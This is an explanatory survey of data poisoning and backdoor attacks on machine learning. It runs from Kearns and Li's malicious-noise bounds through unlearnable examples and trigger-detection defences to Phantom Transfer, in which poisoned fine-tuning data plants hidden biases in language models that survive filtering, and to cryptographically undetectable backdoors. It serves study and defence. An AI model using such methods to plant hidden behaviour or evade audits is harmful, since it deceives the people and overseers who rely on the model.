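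η ≥ e / (1 + e)

A spam filter illustrates the proof. Suppose newsletters make up a share e of uncorrupted mail, and two candidate rules differ only in that rule A labels newsletters spam while rule B labels them legitimate.

1. If rule A is true, honest newsletters labelled "spam" make up (1 − η) × e of the training set. The attacker uses the whole share η for newsletters labelled "ham".
2. If rule B is true, honest newsletters labelled "ham" make up (1 − η) × e of the training set, and the attacker supplies a share η of newsletters labelled "spam".
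3. The two training sets have the same composition when η = (1 − η) × e, which means η = e / (1 + e).
4. The learner then receives the same data, with the same probabilities, whichever rule is true. Any fixed decision about newsletters is wrong in one of the two cases, and the error in that case is e.

An attacker needs about 0.99% of the data to put an error target of 1% out of reach. Out of 10,100 messages, 10,000 are honest on average, including 100 newsletters, and the attacker writes the other 100. The learner gets 100 newsletters labelled "spam" and 100 labelled "ham". Ten times as many messages would give it 1,000 of each, and more computing power would not help because nothing in the data favours either rule. For an error target of 10%, the attacker needs about 9.1% of the data. An attacker with a larger share can keep the labels balanced by making some of the extra examples honest.

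Kearns and Li's own proof uses four inputs instead of two groups, because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately. The proof applies to almost any collection of rules in which two rules partly overlap.

The argument assumes that the learner settles on a fixed rule. A rule that tosses a coin for every newsletter is wrong about half of them in both cases, so its error is only e/2. The attacker can still force errors, but needs a larger share of the training data to force the same error rate. If newsletters make up 2% of honest mail, the coin-tossing rule has an error of 1%, and the attacker needs a share of 0.02 / 1.02, or 1.96%, to force it.

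The attack works because it concentrates on newsletters. If careless staff mislabelled 10% of all messages at random, about 90 of every 100 newsletters would still have the right label, and a majority vote would recover the rule. Learners can cope with random label errors at any rate below 50% for many collections of rules.

### What a learner can still achieve

Kearns and Li also proved a positive result that nearly matches their limit. Suppose some rule in a finite collection fits honest data perfectly and η is below e/4. A rule with an error of e or more disagrees with at least 3e/4 of the training data, because most of the data is honest. The true rule disagrees only with the attacker's examples, which make up less than e/4 of the data. With enough data, a learner can therefore keep its error below e by choosing any rule that disagrees with at most e/2 of the examples.

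An attacker who controls 1% of the data can thus force an error of about 1% on any learner, and a good enough learner can keep the error to about 4%. Suppose a filter looks for 50 particular words, and each rule requires some of them to be present and others to be absent. There are 3⁵⁰ such rules, and with about 35,000 examples of each label, the proof guarantees an error below 4% with 95% confidence. If one of these rules fitted honest mail, a dictionary attack with slightly less than 1% of the messages could not make the filter useless. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore does not have to do as much damage as it did to SpamBayes.

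The limit still rules out a defence that works perfectly on every data distribution. Without an attacker, more data can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, but with η = 1% the error may stay near 1%. This extra error is small, and it arises only if the learner has no other way to choose between the two rules. A few newsletters with labels from a trusted source would show which rule is correct.

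Finding a rule that fits well enough can take far too long. For the word rules above, Kearns and Li showed that any method that gets close to the limit in a reasonable time would also give a better approximate solution to set cover, the famously hard problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. They also found a general method, though it tolerates less corrupted data. If an efficient learner needs s honest examples, the method runs it repeatedly on fresh batches of s examples and keeps the rule that disagrees least with further data. Only one batch has to be clean. With s = 1,000 and η = 0.69%, about one batch in a thousand is clean, so a few thousand runs will probably include one. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the tolerated share as roughly log(s)/s.

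Learning also takes more data as η approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the necessary number of examples, up to a constant factor, as

e/Δ² + d/Δ

Here Δ is the gap between η and e / (1 + e), and d is the VC dimension, which measures how freely a collection of rules can label inputs. Rules of the form "spam if the message has more than k exclamation marks" have a VC dimension of 1, because any rule that labels one message spam also labels every message with more exclamation marks spam. For e = 1% and d = 10, the formula gives 20,000 examples when η is 0.89% and 1.1 million when η is 0.98%. When η is close to the limit, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples can need more data than the best method.

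### Malicious and nasty noise

Theorists call Valiant's model malicious noise. Chance decides which examples the attacker may replace, so most honest newsletters stay in the training set. In the nasty noise model, from 2002, the attacker sees the whole training set and picks which examples to replace. In a set of 10,000 honest messages with 100 newsletters, a nasty attacker can create an even split by relabelling 50 of the newsletters, which is 0.5% of the data. A malicious attacker needs 0.99%. Someone who can only send mail to a filter resembles the malicious attacker, whereas someone who can edit the stored training set resembles the nasty one.

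If a perfect rule exists and the VC dimension is finite, a learner with unlimited computing power can keep its error to the order of η under both nasty and malicious noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, investigated whether efficient learners, which must finish in polynomial time, also do about equally well under both.

Any efficient learner that works for every data distribution and tolerates a given share of malicious noise can be converted into one that tolerates the same share of nasty noise, with almost the same accuracy. The nasty attacker's main advantage is that he can remove honest examples of his choice. Removing examples has the same effect as changing how often each input occurs, which a learner that works for every distribution can already handle.

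The answer changes when the learner only has to work for one known distribution. Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography requires. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For any chosen factor, they construct tasks in which efficient learners tolerate that many times more malicious noise than nasty noise. In these tasks, the labels of some inputs encode a secret key, with many copies of each bit, and all the other labels look random to anyone without the key. A malicious attacker can add copies of a bit with the opposite value but cannot remove the honest copies. The learner can therefore detect the tampering from the contradiction and use an error-correcting code to recover the key from the remaining bits. A nasty attacker can overwrite the honest copies and leave no contradiction, and then no efficient learner gets more than 51%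 of the labels right.

Blanc and colleagues call this task artificial, and they prove that the gap is much smaller for many learners. Some learners ignore contradictory examples, so adding the same input once with each label doesn't change their output. Against such a learner, a malicious attacker can cancel an honest example by adding the same input with the opposite label, and can then add a false example. This takes two examples where a nasty attacker needs one, so the share of noise that efficient learners of this kind can tolerate differs between the two attackers by a factor of about two at most.

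### Attacks on one chosen input

An attacker may care about a single prediction, such as whether a filter blocks a competitor's bid. In the usual model of targeted poisoning, the attacker knows the test input and can replace a share η of the training examples, but the learner doesn't know which input is the target. The error is the share of test inputs that the attacker could make the learner get wrong, using a separate attack for each.

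Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that when some rule in the collection fits honest data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order η × d, where η is the fraction of training data the attacker can corrupt and d is the collection's VC dimension. The error grows with d because the attacker can aim all the corrupted data at whichever test input comes up.

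Suppose d is 101, η is 0.1% and the training set has 100,000 examples. One input is very common, and each of the other 100 has a probability of 0.05%, so the rare inputs account for 5% of the tests. The rules can label these inputs in every possible way, so the label of one reveals nothing about another. Each rare input occurs about 50 times in the training set, and the attacker can change 100 examples, enough to relabel every copy of the test input. A learner that follows those labels is wrong on nearly 5% of all tests, while one that ignores them has to guess and is wrong on about 2.5%. An attacker who did not know the test input could relabel only about two of the rare inputs, causing an error of 0.1%.

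To limit the damage, Hanneke and colleagues split the training set into about 7ηn groups, where n is the number of examples, train a rule on each group and let the rules vote. In the example, this gives 700 groups of about 143 examples. The attacker can affect at most 100 groups, so the vote goes wrong only if at least 250 of the rules trained on the other groups are already wrong about the test input. This method keeps the error below 42ηd. Counting votes in this way can also certify individual predictions.

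That upper bound matches the unavoidable error only in how it grows with η and d. For d = 1 and η = 0.1%, it is 4.2%, but for d = 101 it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The proven lower bound is ηd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller, and Hanneke and colleagues leave closing the gap as an open problem. Large neural networks typically have an enormous VC dimension, so the upper bound is useless for them even at a tiny η. The lower bound doesn't show that they must fail, since it relies on a distribution with many rare, unrelated inputs.

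### When the corrupted share shrinks

If the attacker can change only a fixed number of examples, η falls towards zero as the training set grows. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, showed that learning is then still possible under targeted attack. One of their methods trains on a small random sample of the data. If an attacker has changed 100 of a million examples, a random sample of 100 has at most a 1% chance of containing any of them. With more data, the sample can grow while this probability falls. This method works only if the attacker can't predict the sample, but Gao and colleagues also give a voting method that doesn't have this requirement.

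They also proved a negative result for an attacker who controls a constant share of the training data, however small. The inputs lie on two circles, one directly above the other, and each rule is a flat plane through the point midway between them. Points on the upper circle are labelled +1, and points on the lower circle are labelled −1. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can flip the labels on an arc of 2.4 degrees around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane then fits the altered data perfectly, so a learner that reliably finds a perfectly fitting plane gets the target wrong. The attacker can do this to any point, so the error under attack is close to 100%. By placing the arc at random around the target, the attacker can also defeat learners whose answer is not a plane.

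This result is compatible with Hanneke and colleagues' bound for these rules, which is far below 100% when η is small, because Gao and colleagues consider learners whose error without an attack falls to zero as the data grows. Such a learner must eventually learn the pattern in a tiny arc, whether real or planted. The voting learner keeps its groups small, so most groups contain no examples from the flipped arcs, and it never learns patterns that rare. It gives up some accuracy on honest data to resist the attack. In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that more accurate models can be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, possibly because they memorise more of their training data.

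### When no rule fits perfectly

People disagree about whether newsletters are spam, so even the best filter makes some mistakes. The simplest model of such data has a single input, whose label is decided by tossing a coin with an unknown bias. The learner sees n training tosses and has to predict one more. The attacker knows how that toss came out and can change a share η of the training tosses.

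Suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so changing 150 tosses, or 1.5%, is almost always enough to reverse the majority. The attacker can therefore make the prediction wrong more than 99% of the time, while guessing would be wrong only half the time. With a million tosses, the attacker needs to change only 0.15% of them, so more data makes this learner easier to attack.

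Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same data, has this weakness. A sensible learner predicts tails after seeing only tails, and heads after seeing only heads. As the coin's chance of landing heads increases from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts heads also rises continuously from 0 to 1, so it equals one half for some bias. At that bias, concentration of measure ensures that nearly every training set is within roughly √n changes of one that produces the other answer. Hanneke and colleagues also give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best rule's error plus a constant times ηd, so deterministic learners can still do well when the best rule is rarely wrong.

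Randomness removes the sharp tipping point. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that draws about 1/η training tosses at random and follows their majority. For η = 1%, it draws 100. By changing 1% of a large training set, the attacker adds one head to this sample on average, but the number of heads typically varies by about five by chance. The probability of a wrong prediction for a fair coin therefore rises only from 50% to about 58%. Without an attack, the small sample reduces the learner's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

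For larger collections of rules, the learner picks a rule at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(−t × the rule's error on the training data)

where t is a number that depends on η. If there are 1,000 rules and η is 0.01%, Chornomaz and colleagues' formula sets t to about 263. The attacker can change a rule's training error by at most 0.01 percentage points, which changes its probability of being picked by about 5% at most. A rule whose training error is two percentage points higher than another's is about 200 times less likely to be picked. The learner thus favours accurate rules without letting a small change in the data decide between them. For an infinite collection, it starts by using a small sample to choose a finite set of representative rules.

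Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the excess error over the best rule is then of order √(ηd), apart from logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better. The coin example shows why. With η = 1%, a good learner should rarely predict heads if the coin lands heads 40% of the time, and usually predict heads if it does so 60% of the time. The attacker can shift the coin's apparent chance of heads by one percentage point in either direction, a range of two points. Ten such ranges cover the distance from 40% to 60%, so within at least one of them the probability of predicting heads must rise by about a tenth of its total increase.

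The square root makes a large difference when η is small. If ηd is 0.01%, its square root is 1%, a hundred times as large. More data doesn't necessarily help, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which an excess error of this order keeps recurring as the training set grows.

The attacker gains nothing by seeing the learner's random choices if the learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads whenever the original method would do so with a probability of at least r. For a fair coin and η = 1%, the attacker can raise that probability from 50% to 58%, which changes the prediction only if r falls between those two values. Once r is known, the learner is deterministic and has a tipping point, but the coin's bias was fixed before r was drawn, so the attacker could not choose a bias to match that tipping point.

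The constants are loose, as they are in the bound for perfect rules. For a VC dimension of 1 and one corrupted example in a million, Chornomaz and colleagues' general guarantee limits the excess error only to about 53%. The simple coin learner loses only about eight percentage points on a fair coin, even when one toss in a hundred is corrupt.

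## Why planted patterns look like ordinary features to a learner

The attackers in these theorems can write false labels. Nakkiran pointed out that an attacker can also ruin a training set in which every label is correct, and that this follows from the results of Ilyas and colleagues. They labelled altered dogs "frog" in their fixed-target training set, and a network trained on it could recognise real frogs. If someone moves every label back by one class, so that "frog" becomes "dog" and "horse" becomes "frog", the altered dogs carry their correct label. The names of the labels don't affect training, so a network trained on the relabelled set learns the same patterns as before under different names, and it labels real frogs "dog".

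After the renaming, the network labels only 16.2% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The 43.7% that it used to label correctly now get the label of the class before their own. The attacker has changed each training photograph by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, and anyone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Nakkiran deduced the 43.7% figure from published results and expected that an attacker could force any other rearrangement of the labels too.

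### Adversarial examples as poison

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, used 250 steps of PGD to turn every training photograph into an adversarial example for that network, and kept the original labels. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered photographs. The table shows a new ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary photographs when each brightness value in its training images was changed by at most 8/255.

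| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.56% |
| Random noise added | 90.52% |
| Error-minimising noise added | 19.85% |
| Adversarial examples, true labels | 6.25% |
| Adversarial examples, labels given by the first network | 75.69% |

A network trained on the altered images labelled 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of the same photographs without the changes. Random noise of the same size did little harm, so the damage comes from the particular patterns that the attack adds. The network's mistakes also matched the attack. When the attack had pushed dogs towards "cat", the network learned that faint catlike patterns mean "dog", and then labelled real cats as dogs.

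The last row of the table repeats the relabelling idea. Robust features probably account for some of the 75.69%, because an attack with no fixed target tends to push a photograph towards a class it already resembles. The matching mistakes are better evidence that the perturbations contain features of other classes. Fowl and colleagues also checked whether the altered images merely pass on the first network's decisions, as Wallace had suggested. They used that network to label pictures of house numbers with CIFAR-10 classes, and training on those pictures did not give comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10.

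On ImageNet, changes of up to 8/255 with no fixed target reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while assigning each class its own wrong target reduced it to 1.45%. The researchers suggest that an attack with no fixed target pushes most images into a few classes, so the added patterns predict the label poorly and the network doesn't use them. With a separate target for every class, the added patterns predict the label very well.

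The attack is far weaker when the attacker controls only part of the data. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs were left clean, a network trained on the mixture reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly better than the 82.30% reached by one trained on the clean photographs alone. An attacker would therefore have to alter nearly the whole training set, whereas the dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed only 1% of the messages.

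### Photographs made unlearnable

Someone who publishes photographs controls all of them, and may want to stop others from training on them. A social media company could alter its users' pictures imperceptibly before release, so that people can still enjoy them but a network trained on them learns nothing useful. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples. The error-minimising noise in the table is an early version, which lowers the loss on each image until a network has almost nothing left to learn from it. Fowl and colleagues tried their own method on a face recognition dataset in which only some people's pictures were protected. The network's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%, while error-minimising noise reduced it to 16%.

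The protection has worked poorly against people who train in other ways. Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, got 85.11% from images protected by Fowl's method, about the same as from clean ones. Two other methods worked better. Robust error-minimising noise, which its designers built to withstand adversarial training, held accuracy to 51.09%, and One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel, held it to 12.20%. That pixel can probably change by far more than the 4/255 the adversarial training allowed for.

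One-Pixel Shortcut is easy to detect, however. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a simple linear classifier to each training set, and it reproduced 48% of the training labels for clean photographs and 100% for those protected by One-Pixel Shortcut. Real photographs of cats and dogs are never that easy to tell apart, so anyone who knows this can spot the planted pattern. Another method, autoregressive perturbations, passed the test with 49%, but adversarial training brought accuracy back to about 80%.

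Most people who train image classifiers now start from a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that this defeats much of the protection. Without any protection, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Protection | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
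| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

BAIT, their own method, ties the added pattern to a wrong class strongly enough to override what the network already knows. It still worked after most image compression, but at the harshest setting accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 74% for clean images compressed the same way. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found a simpler way around five older methods, which was to keep the early layers of a pretrained network fixed during training. With the first two of four blocks fixed, the network reached between 43% and 79% accuracy, compared with 12% to 18% in ordinary training. They argue that the early layers already respond to the shapes and textures of natural objects and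 so filter out noise that resembles neither.

Mixing in unaltered data also helps someone train on protected data. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that existing methods protect less when the owner has altered only part of the data. Altering a whole class works better. When every bird picture was altered and the other classes were left clean, the network recognised almost no birds.

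The owner is at a disadvantage because they have to publish the photographs before knowing how anyone will train on them. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), found that researchers had tested most protections only against opponents who adapt little or not at all, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce. The survey recommends measuring how much extra data and computing it takes to learn from protected images, instead of asking whether the protection makes learning impossible. By that standard, the older methods still make training harder, but they don't prevent a determined user from doing it.

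### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model, and its trigger is the input pattern that activates it. In the standard demonstration, an attacker pastes a small red square onto about 1% of the training images and labels them all "dog". The trained network classifies ordinary images well, but it labels a horse as a dog if the picture has a red square pasted on it. The usual defences treat the altered images as outliers and try to remove them.

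Khaddaj, Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature. To a learning algorithm, the red square is a feature that predicts "dog", just like floppy ears.

They support this with three cases. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. Yet each altered training picture was a fairly plausible, correctly labelled photograph of a cat in a hat, and better photo editing could have made it look untouched.

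ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to another picture is enough to make a network give that label. Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes networks more likely to classify them as "deer". By most definitions, these patterns would count as backdoors if someone had planted them, but the networks learned them from photographs that no one had tampered with.

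Detecting planted patterns requires assumptions beyond the training data. Suppose 2% of the cats in a training set wear hats. Their owners may have dressed them up, or an attacker may have edited the hats in and produced identical files. A detector that looks only at the training set must give the same result in both cases, so it either flags genuine photographs or misses an attack. Kearns and Li's proof about malicious errors also uses two explanations that produce the same data.

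### What existing defences assume

If every defence needs assumptions, it helps to know which ones each defence makes. Khaddaj and colleagues found four kinds of assumption, and an attacker can violate each kind.

Many defences rely on altered examples forming a separate cluster in a trained network's activations. This works against a broad range of attacks. But an attacker who knows about the defence can design examples that cluster with the clean ones, and researchers have built such attacks.

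Other defences assume something about the trigger, for example that it changes the image only slightly in ℓ2 distance. A hat used as a trigger violates this assumption by covering a large patch of the picture, but people don't notice anything odd because hats are ordinary objects.

A defence by Jin and colleagues ignores the trigger's appearance and assumes that altered examples don't help the network classify clean ones. This assumption is reasonable when the labels are false, since a picture of a horse with a red square labelled "dog" doesn't help the network recognise dogs. It can fail when the attacker adds triggers only to correctly labelled images, because a picture of a dog with a red square still teaches the network something about dogs.

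Some defences, such as certified voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data, assume that the features a network needs appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. But in real datasets, some features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples. A defence that ignores all rare features loses these along with the attacker's trigger, so it can stay accurate only by limiting its guarantee to small attacks.

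### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They consider features that are either present in an image (1) or absent (0), and measure how quickly a network learns to use one as it sees more examples. Let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with the feature, after training on a set that contains exactly k other examples with it. The output is the margin by which the network prefers the label that the example carries. Then

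strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The appearance of a rare dog breed is a strong feature in this sense because one more picture of the breed makes the network noticeably better at recognising it, while one more picture with some grass in it makes hardly any difference.

To see how a trigger behaves, researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The more red squares a network had seen, the more firmly it gave the attacker's label to other images with the square. The number of red squares did not affect its output on clean images.

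The argument for the assumption is that a successful backdoor must be strong at some number of altered examples. g must be low with no altered examples, or the network would already have the weakness, and high with all of them, or the attack would have failed. It must therefore climb steeply somewhere in between. The formal assumption goes further and requires that at a particular fraction of the altered examples, here one half, the trigger be stronger than every other feature that appears in equally many images.

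To find the trigger without knowing what it looks like, they estimate how much each training example influences the output on every other one. The strength of any feature is then approximately

(average influence on examples with the feature of another example with it) − (average influence on them of an example without it)

Altered examples reinforce one another, so the method searches for the group of images with the highest value. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the set of altered examples if the trigger is stronger than other features by a large enough margin and the influence estimates are accurate enough. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so they start from random groups and swap images in and out as long as this raises the group's total value. They repeat this search 1,000 times for each group size, then remove the 10% of images that turn up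 most often.

They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy for four of them on test images that contain the trigger. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both look for separate clusters inside the network.

| Attack | Images altered | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Jin's defence | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
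| False labels | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| True labels, images also perturbed | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| True labels, trigger only | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method restored accuracy to at least 83% in all eight cases but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Jin's defence did slightly better in six cases and worse in the two where the attacker used true labels and added nothing except the trigger, which is the kind of attack that should violate the defence's assumption.

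The second row, where the attacker had altered 5% of the images, needed a correction. A random half of the data contained so many triggers that the networks had already learned the pattern completely. One more example changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero and the trigger looked weak. The strength estimates scored only 60.9 at separating altered images from clean ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data raised the score to 99.3. The argument establishes that g must climb somewhere but not where, so a defender who doesn't know how many images the attacker altered may have to try several subset sizes.

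A more basic objection to the assumption is that a network's owner has a reason to single out the planted trigger even when some natural feature is stronger. Deleting the natural feature would reduce accuracy and leave the attacker's pattern in place. Khaddaj and colleagues say a defence has no such reason, because the stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger. The eight attacks were all of two common types, on a dataset of small images, so the results don't show whether the method would find hats in ImageNet or a trigger that its designer had deliberately kept weak.

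### How much of the argument is proved

The hats, the tennis ball and the antlers are examples, and they don't show that planted patterns are always "impossible to detect". The argument about identical files is a proof, but it applies only when honest people could have produced the same data. An attacker who uses red squares could still be detected, since honest photographers rarely put a red square in the same corner of 500 pictures. How serious the problem is in practice depends on how many useful triggers have an innocent explanation, and three examples are too few to establish that.

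Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a broader theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They treat detection as a statistical test and show that there is no universal detector, meaning one that works without any knowledge of the attacker, unless the data can take very few different values. They conclude that every working detector must assume something about the attacker, openly or not. They stress that the theorem doesn't rule out detection in specific situations, where several published methods succeed.

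Training a network to ignore triggers is not much easier than detecting the altered examples, according to *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021). The paper proves that filtering out enough of the altered examples and learning a classifier that resists the trigger are nearly equivalent problems statistically, so a solution to either one gives a solution to the other. In its trials on handwritten digits, the loss that remained after adversarial training rose with the share of altered examples, so a high remaining loss may be a warning sign. Adversarial training trains the network to give the same answer with and without a small change, and examples with a trigger and a false label conflict with that goal. The defender still has to guess what kind of change the trigger might be.

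### What partial knowledge is worth

Even a little outside information can help the defender choose between the two explanations for the hats. Suppose the defender has 1,000 cat photographs from a trusted source, and three of the cats wear hats. If 60 out of every 1,000 cats in the scraped training set wear them, something has made hats more common there. But the comparison works only if the defender thinks to count hats, and it doesn't show whether the extra hats came from an attacker or from a website that held a costume contest.

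Examples of the trigger itself help a defender much more. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that follow a rule, such as a style of writing. The attacker can produce endless new triggers this way, so the defender cannot block them one at a time and needs to recover the rule. Kaneko proves that a defender who can inspect the model can do this with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, provided that the rule entered the model only through the labels of the poisoned data.

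The attacker's training procedure takes inputs marked "trigger" or "not a trigger" and produces a model that reacts to new triggers and to little else. The procedure is therefore a method for learning the trigger rule from examples. A defender with a similar set of marked inputs can reconstruct the rule by running the same procedure and observing when the resulting model reacts. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack and reconstruction succeeded or failed together. When the defender had exact labels, both sides also needed nearly the same number of examples.

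The theorem assumes that the defender has marked inputs, which a training set doesn't provide. A defender might collect them from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating a past attack, but rare triggers make both difficult. Existing tools can guess the labels, but the defender then needs more examples, and the extra number grows with the complexity of the rule. Recovering a rule is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The theorem doesn't apply to backdoors hidden by cryptography, whose makers use channels other than labels.

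### Poison that survives filtering

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that a defender can't filter out even with exact knowledge of how it works. The victim is a company that fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The poisoned dataset looks like everyday requests with short, sensible answers. A model trained on it develops a hidden bias in favour of a target the attacker chose, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan.

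The researchers tried 11 defences that work on the data before training, including a control that removed a tenth of the examples at random. Some looked for unusual word frequencies, and some for outliers in a numerical representation of the text. In one, the researchers told another language model the target and the mechanism, then had it read the examples. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, country or similar. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

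| Target | Random tenth removed | Filtered by an informed model | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

On these datasets, the word counts and the model-based filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The same filters caught every altered example in a dataset with an older kind of backdoor, where a strange word revealed the attack. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of even the strongest defences marginal, but that understates what paraphrasing did in some cases. In the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on actual samples of the poison completely removed that model's fondness for Stalin, but left the rates for the other three targets at 34%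 to 56%.

In these tests every example in the dataset was poisoned, except when the researchers varied the proportion. Success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack therefore requires much more control over the data than planting a red square does, and it suits someone who supplies an entire dataset.

Unlike the defender in the argument about hats, who doesn't know what to look for, this defender knows the target and the mechanism, but a single example contains too little evidence to act on. The classifier trained on samples of the poison correctly identified which of five datasets an example came from about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too inaccurate to judge one example, but over 1,000 examples it means about 300 correct answers instead of 200, a gap far too large to be luck. A defender with comparable samples to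 learn from might therefore detect the poison by testing the whole dataset, even where filtering individual examples fails.

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from, checks on the distribution of whole datasets, and audits of the model after training. When they audited models by asking direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, an AI judge reported that something was off in every evaluation of a poisoned model, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Petri, an automated tool in which one model interrogates another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions worked much less well on models poisoned so that the fondness appears only when the user's request contains a trigger.

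They therefore also recommend white-box checks, which examine a model's internal values as well as its answers. An AI auditor could be given access to those values. Alternatively, a defender could compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, or analyse which concepts the training data encourages. They present these checks as promising but unproven. Comparing internal activity requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning that the defender has reason to trust.

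## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Checks on a model's internal values can detect a backdoor only if it leaves a trace there. An attacker who runs the training, rather than only supplying data, can sometimes avoid leaving any trace that a practical test could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using tools from cryptography.

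Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank can easily check its accuracy on applications it withheld from the company. But the company may have built in a secret way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, and could sell this service to applicants. The bank's test applications will almost never contain the right change, so the accuracy check is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

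### What undetectable means

Training uses random numbers, so an honest company could deliver any of a range of models, and so could a dishonest one. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which kind of company produced a given model. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, a number that sets the strength of the secret key. For every such test, the gap

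(chance that it flags a backdoored model) − (chance that it flags an honest model)

must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n.

The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. In the white-box version, the tester also sees the complete model, including every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model.

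### Hiding a backdoor from queries

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions exist. They use digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can verify the signature but nobody else can produce one. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it outputs what the attacker chose, and otherwise it outputs what the original model would.

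A tester could notice a difference only by submitting a validly signed input, which would require forging a signature. Applicants who have bought altered applications can't use them to make new ones, because that would also require forging a signature. Even someone who reads the weights can't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, though they might notice that the model contains a signature checker.

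### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The white-box proofs cover much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer, trained using random Fourier features. Each hidden unit takes the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. Training leaves these random weights fixed and adjusts only how the final answer combines the units.

A dishonest company can run this method faithfully on the bank's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. Its weights look like ordinary bell-curve noise, but they all fit a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a period. Since

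cos(t + π) = −cos(t)

every unit's output changes sign, and the classifier's answer flips.

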